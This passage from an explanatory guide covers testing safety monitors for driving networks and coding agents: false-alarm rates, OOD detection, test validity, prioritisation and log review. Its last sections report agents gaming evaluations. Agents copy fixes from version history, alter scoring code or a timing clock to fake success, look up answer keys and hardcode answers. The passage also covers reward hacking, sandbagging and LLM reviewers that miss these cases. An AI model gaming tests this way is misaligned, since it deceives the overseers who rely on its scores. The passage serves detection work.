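| Simple autoencoder | 0.91 | 381 of 526 (72%) | 898 | 30% | 314 of 526 (60%) | 598 | 34% |
| LSTM | 0.92 | 50 of 513 (10%) | 109 | 32% | 18 of 513 (4%) | 37 | 33% |
| DeepRoad | 0.80 | 172 of 526 (33%) | 1,246 | 12% | 110 of 526 (21%) | 909 | 11% |

A threshold needs its own test, as the LSTM's results show. The LSTM's AUROC is about as high as the variational autoencoder's, but the LSTM missed at least 90% of the failures at the thresholds the procedure produced.

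The variational autoencoder's false-alarm rate in altered conditions was 11.9% at the 5% setting and 5.2% at the 1% setting. Stocco and colleagues expected these rates to exceed the targets, because light rain looks unusual without making the car crash. Some of the false alarms may also have been early warnings, since a window just before a failure window counts as normal.

In normal conditions, the false-alarm rate was 4.6% at the 5% setting and 0.2% at the 1% setting. With one window every three seconds, that means roughly 55 false alarms an hour at the 5% setting and two or three at the 1% setting. Even two or three an hour would be hard for a driver to tolerate. Stocco and colleagues tried stricter targets, but both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate fell close to zero, which they say makes the predictor useless.

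Crashes were also far more common in these drives, at about 3% of windows, than on real roads. If a failure followed one window in 10,000, a monitor with a 77% detection rate and a 4.6% false-alarm rate would raise about 600 false alarms for each true one.

### How to count alarms

The count of 1,027 false alarms leaves out repeats. When several normal windows in a row set off the alarm, Stocco and colleagues count the first and drop the rest, reasoning that the car would already be responding. A fifth detector, a convolutional autoencoder, raised no alarms at the 1% setting, so its results include all 16,242 normal windows in altered conditions. The results for the variational autoencoder at the 5% setting include only 8,649, so the study dropped 7,593 windows as repeats.

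If the missing 7,593 windows were all repeats, the alarm was on in about 53% of normal windows, and each false alarm lasted about 25 seconds on average. A monitor that raised alarms at random in 53% of windows would anticipate about 53% of the failures, so anticipating 77% is less impressive than it seems. Counting a continuous alarm once is still reasonable for a car that hands control to its driver, because the driver takes over only once, but the results should also include the share of time spent in alarm.

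In the introduction to an earlier preprint of the study, with the same title, Stocco et al. (2019) report a detection rate of 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving. Their table gives a false-alarm rate of 4.6% at the setting that reached 77%. The setting with a 1% target had a false-alarm rate of 0.2% in normal driving, but it anticipated only 56% of failures. The published version has the same table but omits the sentence with the 1% figure.

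*Predicting Safety-Critical Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Autoencoders* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020), a short summary of the study, contains a different mistake. It reports that the variational autoencoder predicted 589 of 765 failures with "84/765 false alarms (11%)". The 11% is a share of normal windows, but the summary multiplies it by the number of failures to get 84. The two counts imply a precision of 88%, while the full table gives 28%.

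The claim in both full versions of the paper that SelfOracle predicts failures "up to six seconds in advance" also needs care. Stocco and colleagues varied the gap between the alarm and the failure and found that performance fell only slightly as the gap grew to 60 frames. They warn that the design of the tracks may partly explain this, since the simulated weather changes gradually and looks unusual well before any crash. An alarm six seconds ahead may therefore have detected rain rather than signs of the coming failure.

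### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

SelfOracle detects unfamiliar images, but its developers judged it by how well it predicted crashes. Guérin and colleagues tested how misleading it can be to judge a monitor by how well it detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs instead.

The experiments used three image collections: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, and a set of images of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar images, and three contained images altered by *adversarial attacks*, which are small changes designed to fool a network. With two networks per collection, this gave 54 cases.

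Each experiment used the known labels to simulate a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. The detection rate was the share of the network's errors that this detector caught. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, the median detection rate was below 93%, so in most cases the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed a larger share with altered images and adversarial attacks.

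Its precision was 100% for new classes, because a network can't give the right answer if that answer isn't among its options. Precision dropped sharply for the other sets. In one example, moderately brightening CIFAR-10 images lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. If those images count as unfamiliar, a perfect OOD detector rejects all of them, including the 80% that the network gets right.

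The 7% figure also depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network classifies 93% of familiar images correctly. On a test with 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 from new classes, it makes 700 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the new ones, so a perfect OOD detector catches 93% of all errors. If the test instead has 9,900 familiar images and 100 from new classes, the network makes 693 errors on the familiar images and 100 on the new ones, and the same detector catches 13%. New classes may be rare in live operation, so even a perfect OOD detector could miss most of the errors there.

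Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 cases, first by OOD detection and then by error detection, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which raises an alarm when an image's features fall outside boxes drawn around the training examples, clearly had the highest detection rate for errors but did not stand out at OOD detection. For the other five monitors, they used the threshold with the best F1, so the comparison shows how well each of those five could do with an ideal threshold.

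They suggest an easy way to improve monitors that predict errors, which is to leave out the training images that the network misclassifies, since these are poor examples of safe inputs. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out before drawing the boxes raised the average detection rate of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at about 68%.

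Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, mentions an alternative definition, under which a detector should flag inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". A brightened photo that the network classifies correctly then need not count as OOD. But the survey notes that most research concerns new classes, so a good benchmark result usually shows only that a detector can recognise new classes.

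Later work has mostly supported the distinction. Li and colleagues argue that common scores are poor at recognising unfamiliar inputs, and Guérin and colleagues show that even recognising them perfectly would not be enough. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* adopts their idea of a model's scope, which it describes as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. This wording suits a system that estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway, because the estimate is never exactly right and the developers have to decide how much error is acceptable.

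A wrong prediction does not always make the whole system fail. Stocco and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a single steering angle is wrong, because the best angle is generally unknown. A car can recover from one bad angle, but a series of them may take it off the road. For an autonomous system, the final test should therefore count breaches of the system's requirements where possible, and use prediction errors to help explain them.

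### A protocol for testing a detector

The following procedure applies to a driving monitor as well as to one that scores an agent's runs:

1. Define a failure, the unit that can raise an alarm (such as a run or a three-second window), the alarm budget and the shortest useful warning. Do this before looking at any results.
2. Collect natural failures as well as failures caused by injected faults, and report the two separately.
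3. Divide complete runs into one set for fitting the detector, one for choosing the threshold and one for the final test.
4. Put simple baselines through the same test.
5. Fix the threshold, run the final test once, and report the counts of true alarms, false alarms and missed failures along with the AUROC.
6. Measure the time between each true alarm and the failure.
7. Recalculate the precision for the failure rate expected in use.

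**Natural and injected failures.** Teams need to inject faults because natural failures take so long to collect. If 10 runs in 10,000 fail, a team needs about 100,000 runs to record 100 failures. But the team also decides how visible the injected faults are. SelfOracle's driving networks did not crash in normal conditions, so its test has no failures like the tar seam on a dry, sunny road. An input monitor may do much worse on those. Later driving monitors use the driving network's own uncertainty instead, such as the one in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco).

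Injected changes can also be too large. Stocco and colleagues criticise an evaluation by Henriksson and others that used images of highways for training and images of cities for testing. For the coding agent, an injected fault might be a tool that returns corrupted output, and a natural failure might be an old run whose fix turned out to be wrong. If a detector catches 95% of the injected faults and 20% of the natural failures, the 20% is the better guide to how it will perform in use.

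**Data for tuning.** Developers who choose a threshold on the test data will overestimate the detector's performance, a problem that affected the braking experiments by Cai and Koutsoukos. They can also overestimate it if they tune on half of a set of foggy drives and test on the other half, because the threshold then suits a hazard they knew about. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a study of threshold selection by Guérin and three co-authors, therefore compares four tuning sets. One contains only familiar images, and the others add examples of the hazard in the final test, of other hazards, or of both. The test images never overlap with the tuning images. A team can copy this design by keeping at least one type of injected fault out of its tuning data.

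The same study shows that choosing a threshold by F1, a standard measure, can make the monitor useless. In the study's early trials, the monitor rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments when the threshold was chosen this way. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the precision and R is the detection rate. A monitor that rejects everything has R = 1, and its precision equals the share s of errors in the data, so its F1 is 2s/(1 + s). If 80% of the tuning examples are errors, that F1 is 0.89, and a useful threshold may not score higher.

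To fix this, the researchers tried both rebalancing the tuning data and replacing F1 with the *g-mean*, √(R(1 − f)), where R is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. The g-mean is zero for a monitor that rejects everything, but it doesn't account for how rare failures are. The detector with 8% precision at the start of this section has a g-mean of 0.94, so developers who use the g-mean still need to check the number of alarms against their budget.

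**Baselines.** The most basic baseline is an alarm raised at random for the same share of the time as the detector's. The next simplest are a single obvious measure, such as the number of steps in an agent's run, and the model's own confidence. In the SelfOracle study, the simple autoencoder did about as well as the variational one, and slightly better at the 1% setting. Stocco and colleagues compared both with DeepRoad, which they had to reimplement. It was so slow that they gave it only 3,000 training images. The study didn't test the average brightness of each frame, which might have been harder to beat because it would probably reveal nightfall and perhaps fog.

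A test needs enough cases to estimate the detection and false-alarm rates precisely. If a detector catches 9 of 10 failures, its true detection rate is between about 55% and nearly 100%, with 95% confidence. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 harmless runs with no false alarms. These figures assume independent cases. SelfOracle's 16,242 normal windows in altered conditions came from only 63 drives, so they carry much less information than the same number of independent windows would.

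**Time before the failure.** An average or maximum warning time can hide many late alarms, so the share of failures that had at least the necessary warning is more useful. At 30 miles per hour, a vehicle travels about 54 metres during four seconds of warning. For the coding agent, the number of steps left before an irreversible action matters more than the number of seconds. An alarm just after the agent deletes the settings folder counts as a detection by the usual definition, but it comes too late to save the folder.

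The team should repeat the test whenever it retrains the model, even if the detector's own code hasn't changed. Henriksson reports that the performance of OOD detectors varied with the network's stage of training. A threshold that met the alarm budget for one version of a network may therefore not meet it for the next.

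## Checking and choosing test cases before deployment

Before a team releases a lane-keeping car, it has to decide which cases to test the car on. The team can record cases on the road, generate them by altering existing images, or build them in a simulator. The scores used to monitor a system can also help find generated images that no camera would produce, conditions missing from the test set, and the cases most worth running when time is short.

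### Test inputs that no system would meet

A *test generator* starts from an image with a known label, such as a handwritten 5, and alters it until the network gives a different answer. The generator counts that answer as an error, which is correct only if the image still shows a 5. If the image has become a smudge, no answer is right, but the network still gives one because it usually has no step that rejects bad input. Developers may then spend days on a failure that would never occur in use.

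In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) checked three test generators on eight networks that read handwritten digits or house numbers. They trained a variational autoencoder on the same images as the networks and called a generated image invalid if the autoencoder gave it a low probability. On average, 42% of the generated images were invalid. For handwritten digits, under 1% of DeepXplore's images were invalid when it blacked out parts of the image, but over 90% were invalid when it covered part of the image with a patch. Every image from another generator, DeepConcolic, was invalid.

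These percentages depend heavily on the validator. The autoencoder rejected 36% to 46% of the digits that the third generator, DLFuzz, produced for three of the networks, and under 1% for the fourth. When Dola and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with another density model, the new model rejected all of them. Both models could tell ordinary digits from pictures of clothing with error rates below 2%, but doing well on that task evidently doesn't determine whether a model will reject a slightly altered digit.

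Dola and colleagues then made DeepXplore search for images that fool the network and that the autoencoder rates as probable. For handwritten digits, this gave more than five times as many valid tests from the same 200 starting images. But they used the same autoencoder to judge validity, so a person might not accept all of these tests as valid.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) added human judgement. They ran five generators on handwritten digits and house numbers, and four of them on ImageNet photos. They recruited 220 people online, had two of them judge each image, and dropped the images on which the two disagreed. They also ran two automated validators, SelfOracle (the crash monitor described earlier) and the one by Dola and colleagues. The table shows some of the results.

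| Generator and images | Valid according to SelfOracle | Valid according to people | Valid images that kept their original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad, house numbers | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet photos | 100% | 60% | 83% |

DeepJanus redraws house numbers in black and white. The results look nothing like the training photos, but people can often read them. Sinvad's ImageNet pictures resemble real photos in their small details, so the autoencoder can rebuild them, but people often see no object in them.

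Riccio and Tonella report that the automated validators agreed with people on 78% of the images and call this a good match. However, people judged about 90% of the images valid, so a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often. In the published counts, SelfOracle rejected only 29 of the 95 images that people judged invalid. All 29 were house numbers from DeepJanus, and SelfOracle rejected nearly every image in that group, valid or not. The validator by Dola and colleagues rejected 40 of the 95.

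Even a perfect validity check would miss the problem in the last column, which is that a valid input may no longer match its original label. Sinvad's house numbers mostly look like real digits, but few of them still show the original digit. If a 5 has turned into a 1 and the network reads it as a 1, the generator reports an error although the answer is right. Across the five generators, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. Similarly, if a program rewrites a bug report to make it harder for a coding agent and accidentally changes the requested behavior, the old tests could reject a correct fix.

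Later work has improved the validators. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines several image measures and uses active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that a person should label. It reports significantly better results than reconstruction error alone. *XMutant* (2025) presents a newer generator but still relies on SelfOracle to check images, citing SelfOracle's high agreement with people. It also uses human assessors, which is sensible given the counts above.

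Another reason not to let a validator delete tests is that validators compare an image with the training data, but a test is legitimate if the system could encounter that image within its operational design domain (ODD). A validator might reject a rare traffic sign because the training data contain few examples of it, and the team would lose a test that could reveal a real failure. Using the validator's score to decide which images a person should look at first is safer.

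### Conditions missing from the test set

Hodge and colleagues say a safety argument should show that the data is complete and balanced, among other properties. A simple way to check both is to count the test cases for each combination of conditions in the ODD and compare the counts with field recordings. In this invented example, a team has 1,000 test drives and 10,000 drives recorded by a fleet between April and September. Each cell gives the number of test drives, then recorded drives.

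| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 700 / 5,600 | 60 / 800 | 90 / 1,600 |
| Rain | 110 / 1,000 | 10 / 200 | 0 / 500 |
| Fog | 30 / 180 | 0 / 70 | 0 / 50 |
| Snow | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The test set contains 120 rainy drives and 90 night drives, so it would pass a checklist with one line for rain and another for night. But no test drive took place on a rainy night, although 5% of the recorded drives did. If the car fails on 10% of rainy-night drives and 1% of all others, the failure rate estimated from the test set will be 1%. The rate in use will be 1.45%, and about a third of the failures will happen on rainy nights.

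The team should test rare conditions more often than they occur in the field. If foggy nights make up 0.5% of real driving, a test set of 1,000 drives in the same proportions would include only five foggy-night drives. The team would need about 300 such drives without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on foggy nights is below 1%. To estimate the overall failure rate, the team should then weight each condition's failure rate by its share of real driving.

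The fleet drove only from April to September, so the team can't tell from the field recordings that the table lacks snow. If the operational design domain (ODD) includes snow, the team can find that gap only by checking the table against the ODD. The team may also find conditions in the recordings that are outside the ODD, such as flooded roads. It then has to extend the ODD and test the car under those conditions, or find a way to keep the car off those roads.

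Tables like this soon become too large, since ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations. Testers often compromise by covering every pair of values at least once. There are only 405 pairs, and each drive covers 45 of them. These tests can still miss a failure that requires three conditions together, such as low sun, a wet road and worn paint.

Counting also requires someone to have named the condition and recorded it. To find conditions that nobody has named, the team can use the test set as the reference data and score each field recording by its distance from the nearest test case. An engineer who reviews the highest-scoring recordings may notice that many of them show, for example, roadworks with two sets of lines. The distance has the weaknesses described earlier, so a low score doesn't prove that the test set covers a recording.

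Research on neural networks often uses "coverage" to mean *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen level. Measuring it requires no list of conditions, but invalid tests can increase it too. On one small digit-recognition network, Dola and colleagues found that DeepXplore's valid tests covered 38.5% of the neurons and its invalid tests covered 55.8%. Across all their comparisons on several such measures, the invalid tests scored at least as high as the valid ones 72% of the time. A third of those comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which produced no valid tests. Even so, a team that aims for high neuron coverage could end up collecting useless images.

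### Running the most useful tests first

A team may have thousands of unlabelled recordings and only enough time to label a few hundred, or 2,000 simulated scenarios and track time for 50. It then needs an order in which to run them. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, propose scoring each input by how far the network's internal activations depart from those it produced in training. One of their scores, *distance-based surprise adequacy* (DSA), works for classifiers:

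DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(x_a)‖ / ‖a(x_a) − a(x_b)‖

Here a(x) is the list of activations for the new input x. x_a is the nearest training example to x that the network puts in the same class as x, and x_b is the nearest training example to x_a that the network puts in any other class.

Suppose a network has two activations and sorts marks on the road into painted lines and tar seams. Its training examples of painted lines lie at (1, 1) and (2, 1), and its tar seams lie at (6, 1) and (7, 1). The network calls a new mark at (2, 4) a painted line. The nearest painted line is at (2, 1), 3 units away, and the tar seam nearest to that example is at (6, 1), 4 units from it. The DSA is therefore 3/4 = 0.75.

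A second mark, at (3.9, 1), also counts as a painted line. Its DSA is only 1.9/4 = 0.475, so the team would test it later. But it lies almost halfway between the two classes, where the network could easily be wrong. Kim and colleagues wanted the score to pick out inputs near a class boundary, but the denominator measures the gap between two training examples, not the new input's distance from the other class. If the team instead ranked inputs by the network's confidence, lowest first, the second mark would probably come first.

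"Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy" reports that networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photos were less accurate on more surprising inputs. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) requires classes, so the paper uses a density estimate for networks that output a steering angle. It also warns that an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant, as when a classifier of animals is shown a traffic sign. A team that runs the most surprising inputs first may therefore start with many invalid ones.

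Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared 39 ways of ordering tests, using 100 separately trained networks for each of four tasks. They measured how early each order placed the misclassified inputs. If n is the number of tests, m the number that fail and r₁ to r_m their positions in the order, the score is

APFD = 1 − (r₁ + … + r_m)/(nm) + 1/(2n)

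APFD stands for *average percentage of faults detected*. If two of ten tests fail and they run first and third, the APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. A random order averages 0.5. The table compares DSA with the simplest confidence-based method, which is to run the inputs with the lowest softmax confidence first. The "altered" sets contain the ordinary inputs plus corrupted ones, such as blurred images or text with typing errors.

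| Task | DSA, ordinary | Confidence, ordinary | DSA, altered | Confidence, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 92.5% | 98.2% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| Clothing images | 76.7% | 86.4% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 61.2% | 70.8% | 57.9% | 68.8% |
| Film reviews | 66.2% | 73.5% | 65.2% | 68.9% |

Confidence did better in all eight comparisons and was much faster. Ordering a set of handwritten digits took about one second with confidence and almost 18 minutes with DSA. Neuron coverage was often no better than a random order. The CIFAR-10 scores look low partly because those networks misclassified about 31% of the ordinary photos, and with that many failures even a perfect order scores only about 85%.

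The comparison is reasonably fair to surprise scores. An earlier study had used adversarial images, which tend to lower the network's confidence and so are easy to detect with confidence scores. Weiss and Tonella used images with ordinary corruption instead. The earlier study's own confidence score, *DeepGini* (1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities), fell from above 98% on handwritten digits to 88%. Overall, it did no better than plain softmax confidence.

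DSA and softmax confidence were about equally good at choosing inputs for retraining. On altered film reviews, retraining on inputs chosen by DSA raised accuracy by 0.48 percentage points more than retraining on randomly chosen inputs. For softmax confidence, the difference was 0.38 points.

Combining surprise with confidence may still improve on confidence alone. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) combines them and reports an average APFD at least 48.3% better than surprise-based methods, but only 4.6% to 7.9% better than confidence-type scores. Since the paper tests its own method, the smaller gain needs independent confirmation. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, still describes DeepGini, which is confidence-based, as a standard baseline. Confidence is therefore the sensible starting point unless a team has a good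 reason to use something more complicated.

However, APFD counts each misclassified input as a separate fault. If the lane network fails on 50 frames from the same tunnel, running all 50 first gives a high score, although the team learns little after the first few. Taking only a few cases from each drive or condition avoids this. Running the least confident cases first also puts confident mistakes last, so the team might never run a test with the tar seam.

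The failure rate among the first tests is not an estimate of the failure rate in use. If a team runs the top 200 of 2,000 cases and 60 fail, the rate for the whole set could be anywhere from 3% to 93%. The team therefore needs to reserve some of its tests for cases chosen at random.

### From the simulator to the road

Simulators make rare conditions easy to test, but a simulated failure matters only if something similar could happen on the road. To check whether simulated images resemble real ones, a team can fit an anomaly detector to real recordings and score simulated frames from the same conditions, or run a two-sample test on the two sets. It should also compare two sets of real recordings, since these differ too, and use that difference as a baseline for judging the simulator.

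A detectable difference is not enough to reject the simulator. A classifier might recognise simulated frames from the texture of the trees, which may have no effect on lane detection. A more useful comparison is to rebuild some real drives in the simulator and run the lane network on both versions. If its errors are similar in size and occur in the same places, the unrealistic trees probably don't matter.

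Images are only part of a simulation. In the braking experiments by Cai and Koutsoukos, rain changed the images but not the tyres' grip. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road and about 20 on a wet one, assuming typical grip and ignoring reaction time. A simulator that uses dry-road grip in the rain could therefore show the car stopping safely where a real car would crash, even if the images were realistic. The team should also compare simulated speeds, stopping distances and sensor delays with those recorded in the real world.

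In their Chalmers master's thesis, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (2025), supervised at Volvo, Chen and Wang tested a distance score based on features from the hidden layers of an object detector. They used street scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. Across the whole dataset, the detector performed worse as the distance grew, and the score picked out irrelevant pictures of animals. They did no real-world testing, so the results do not show whether the same relationship or threshold would hold on a road.

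A team can measure how well simulated failures predict real ones by running the same scenarios in the simulator and on a test track. Suppose it runs 40 scenarios, of which 10 fail in the simulator, 8 fail on the track and 5 fail in both. Half of the simulated failures did not recur on the track, and three of the eight track failures did not occur in the simulator, even though the overall failure rates were similar (25% and 20%). The team would have missed those three if it had taken only the 10 simulated failures to the track, so it should also test some scenarios there that the car passed in simulation.

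## Reading test logs for unexpected behaviour

A coding agent can pass a test by working out how to fix the bug or by copying the developers' own fix from the project's version history. Both runs get the same mark, and only the trace shows how the agent passed. A team therefore also needs to read traces before release, starting with the unusual ones.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects problems of this kind from hundreds of logs and from the reports of organisations that test AI systems. Some agents found the answers to security puzzles in online blogs, and others changed the evaluation code so that it reported success. Customer-service agents refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. An agent that makes a small syntax error and an agent that deletes a whole branch of the code both score zero, so pass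 marks do not show how serious a failure was. A solution that passes without cheating may still be poor. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software bugs.

### From traces to named checks

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, set out a procedure based on practice at the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the evaluation group METR and others. For a team looking for unexpected behaviour, the main steps are:

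1. Record each run in full, including the instructions, the model's output, the tool calls and their results, any limits on time or length, and the grader's decision.
2. Compute simple features of each run, such as the number of steps, tool calls and repeated errors.
3. Rank the runs by how unusual they are, or group similar ones.
4. Read the most unusual runs, along with some chosen at random.
5. Turn each finding into a named check with a written definition.
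6. Compare the check with human judgements, then run it on every trace and count the cases.

Dubois and colleagues filter out incomplete runs before the analysis. The team should count these runs separately, because a crash may itself be evidence of a fault.

Tasks differ in length, so a run's step count is most informative when compared with other runs of the same task. One simple anomaly score is |ln(steps/median)|, where the median is the median step count of those other runs. A run with a tenth of the median number of steps scores the same as one with ten times the median. The table shows five invented runs of a task with a median of 30 steps.

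| Run | Steps | Repeated errors | Result | Score | What a reader finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | Pass | 2.30 | The agent copied the fix from the version history |
| B | 150 (the limit) | 118 | Fail | 1.61 | A tool was missing, and the agent kept calling it |
| C | 34 | 1 | Fail | 0.13 | The agent misunderstood the bug |
| D | 90 | 2 | Pass | 1.10 | The agent tried several approaches and fixed the bug properly |
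| E | 28 | 0 | Pass | 0.07 | The fix is wrong for one value that no test covers |

A team that reads the top two runs finds a shortcut and a broken test environment. Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading runs that stop near a limit, and cases where a model solves hard tasks but fails easier ones. Readers can cover more runs by reading only the start and end of some transcripts, or a few turns around a suspicious event.

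A single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. Transluce's tool Docent uses language models to search transcripts. One method in Transluce's *Analysis Plans* is to ask the same question about each transcript separately, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and then group the answers by cause.

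Dubois and colleagues describe turning a finding into a check. Agents had done unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity puzzles, and in some runs the agent called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few of these runs but missed refusals that were worded differently. The researchers then wrote instructions for a language model to sort each run into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal with real progress, quiet avoidance of the task, and persistent refusal.

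*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a similar process with more checks. The researchers had a language model expand a plain description of each behaviour into a detailed rubric, which they edited by hand. They tried the rubrics on 100 randomly chosen runs, rewrote them after spot checks, and had a second model challenge the severe cases. The second model can remove false alarms but can't recover cases the first one missed.

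### How many transcripts to read

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in one run out of 1,000, a reviewer who reads 100 transcripts has about a 10% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 3,000.

By the same formula, if readers find no cases of a behaviour in n runs, the 95% upper bound on its frequency p is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After 100 clean transcripts, the behaviour could still occur in about 3% of runs.

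This bound assumes that readers recognise the behaviour whenever they see it. If they recognise only a share s of cases, the bound rises to 3/(sn). It also assumes that the runs are independent. Dubois and colleagues ran 10 attempts at each of 40 cybersecurity puzzles, for 400 runs in total. If a team found no cases of the behaviour in those runs, the bound would be 0.75% of runs. But if the behaviour depends on the puzzle, the team has only 40 independent observations, and the bound is about 7% of puzzles.

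Ranking runs beats reading them at random only if the top-ranked runs contain the behaviour more often than average. If the top 5% of runs contain 50% of the cases, reading them finds ten times as many cases per run as reading at random. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 behaviour in 100 transcripts, a team needs a ranking that selects transcripts where the behaviour occurs about 3% of the time, or 30 times the average rate.

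METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 labelled transcripts in which 21 models attempted 403 tasks, mostly in software and research. METR used language models as reviewers to rate transcripts for *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by ignoring or bypassing the task's constraints. The best reviewer detected 87% of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which METR estimates its staff could handle.

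Suppose a team has 10,000 runs, 10 of which involve reward hacking. A reviewer with METR's detection and false-positive rates would flag about 9 of them and 500 harmless runs, so 1.7% of the flagged runs would be real cases, 17 times the rate across all runs. Reading 100 of the flagged runs would give the team about an 80% chance of seeing at least one case, compared with 10% for 100 runs chosen at random. For a 95% chance, the team would need to read about 175 flagged runs, compared with 3,000 chosen at random.

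A poor ranking of runs can be worse than none. A team that reads only its longest runs will miss a shortcut that makes runs short. As when ordering test cases, the team should therefore choose some of the runs it reads at random, perhaps 30 in every 100.

The share of runs that a check flags is not a good estimate of how common the behaviour is. If π is the true share, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the flagged share is q = πd + (1 − π)f, so

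π = (q − f)/(d − f)

With METR's figures, a flagged share of 10% implies a true share of about 6%. If a behaviour occurs in one run out of 1,000, the flagged share would be 5.08%, which is so close to the 5% false-alarm rate that a tiny error in that rate would make the estimate useless. In that case, the team has to confirm the flagged runs by hand. If it confirms 9 cases and the detection rate is 87%, the best estimate is about 10 in total.

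### Language models as reviewers

METR's detection rates may not apply to other behaviours. The collection has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking. METR also tested for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, and the best reviewer detected 78% of the cases. Most of the sandbagging examples came from models that METR had told to underperform, and METR warns that these examples are often obvious.

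Reviewers can also miss blatant cases. In one run, an agent tasked with making a program faster altered the clock used by the scoring script so that the program would appear to run 1,000 times as fast. A reviewer based on OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A simple check for unusually large speed-ups might have caught the change.

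METR found its natural examples of reward hacking by looking for unusual scores, searching for keywords and using some automated classification, and then had people review them. This search probably missed many runs. METR presumes that a further 8,229 transcripts are harmless but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If the errors are mostly missed behaviours, METR missed a behaviour in about 490 runs, compared with about 170 unprompted runs in which it labelled one.

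Dubois and colleagues list other weaknesses of model reviewers:

- They can prefer longer outputs, and they sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models.
- They often struggle with material in the middle of a long transcript.
- They sometimes report content that isn't there, or start doing the task instead of judging it.

Requiring the reviewer to cite the relevant log lines helps people catch invented content. A team can also run several models alongside a keyword search and have a person settle the disagreements. People should also read some of the runs that nothing flagged, because a case that every method misses produces no disagreement.

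### Evidence from a large set of agent runs

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They then used Docent to examine 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, the agent found the answer key online. On two benchmarks of scientific computing, some agents wrote plausible answers directly into their programs to pass the tests. Some agents also used the wrong credit card to book flights.

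Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the transcripts that Docent flagged. Their check measures Docent's precision but not how many cases it missed, so there may have been more than eight answer look-ups.

In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though these obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures. On the two scientific benchmarks, almost every run, including the successful ones, contained at least one failed tool call. Checking for the presence of an error is therefore a poor way to find unusual runs there, and counting repeated errors may be more useful.

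### Unusual results and faulty tests

Log review can also show that a test is at fault. Kapoor and colleagues found that an agent supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had real test cases among the examples in its instructions. They learned this only after paying for the runs, and dropped the agent from their results.

A low score can be just as misleading. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in a METR test suite led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that overly strict marking on CORE-Bench led to one of 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. In their own study of the airline tasks in τ-Bench (also called TAU-bench), errors and ambiguities in the tasks lowered the agents' results by nearly 50% on a measure that requires an agent to succeed in all five attempts. Such a measure magnifies small faults. If the marking wrongly rejects one correct solution in five,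 an agent that always solves the task correctly will pass all five attempts only 33% of the time.

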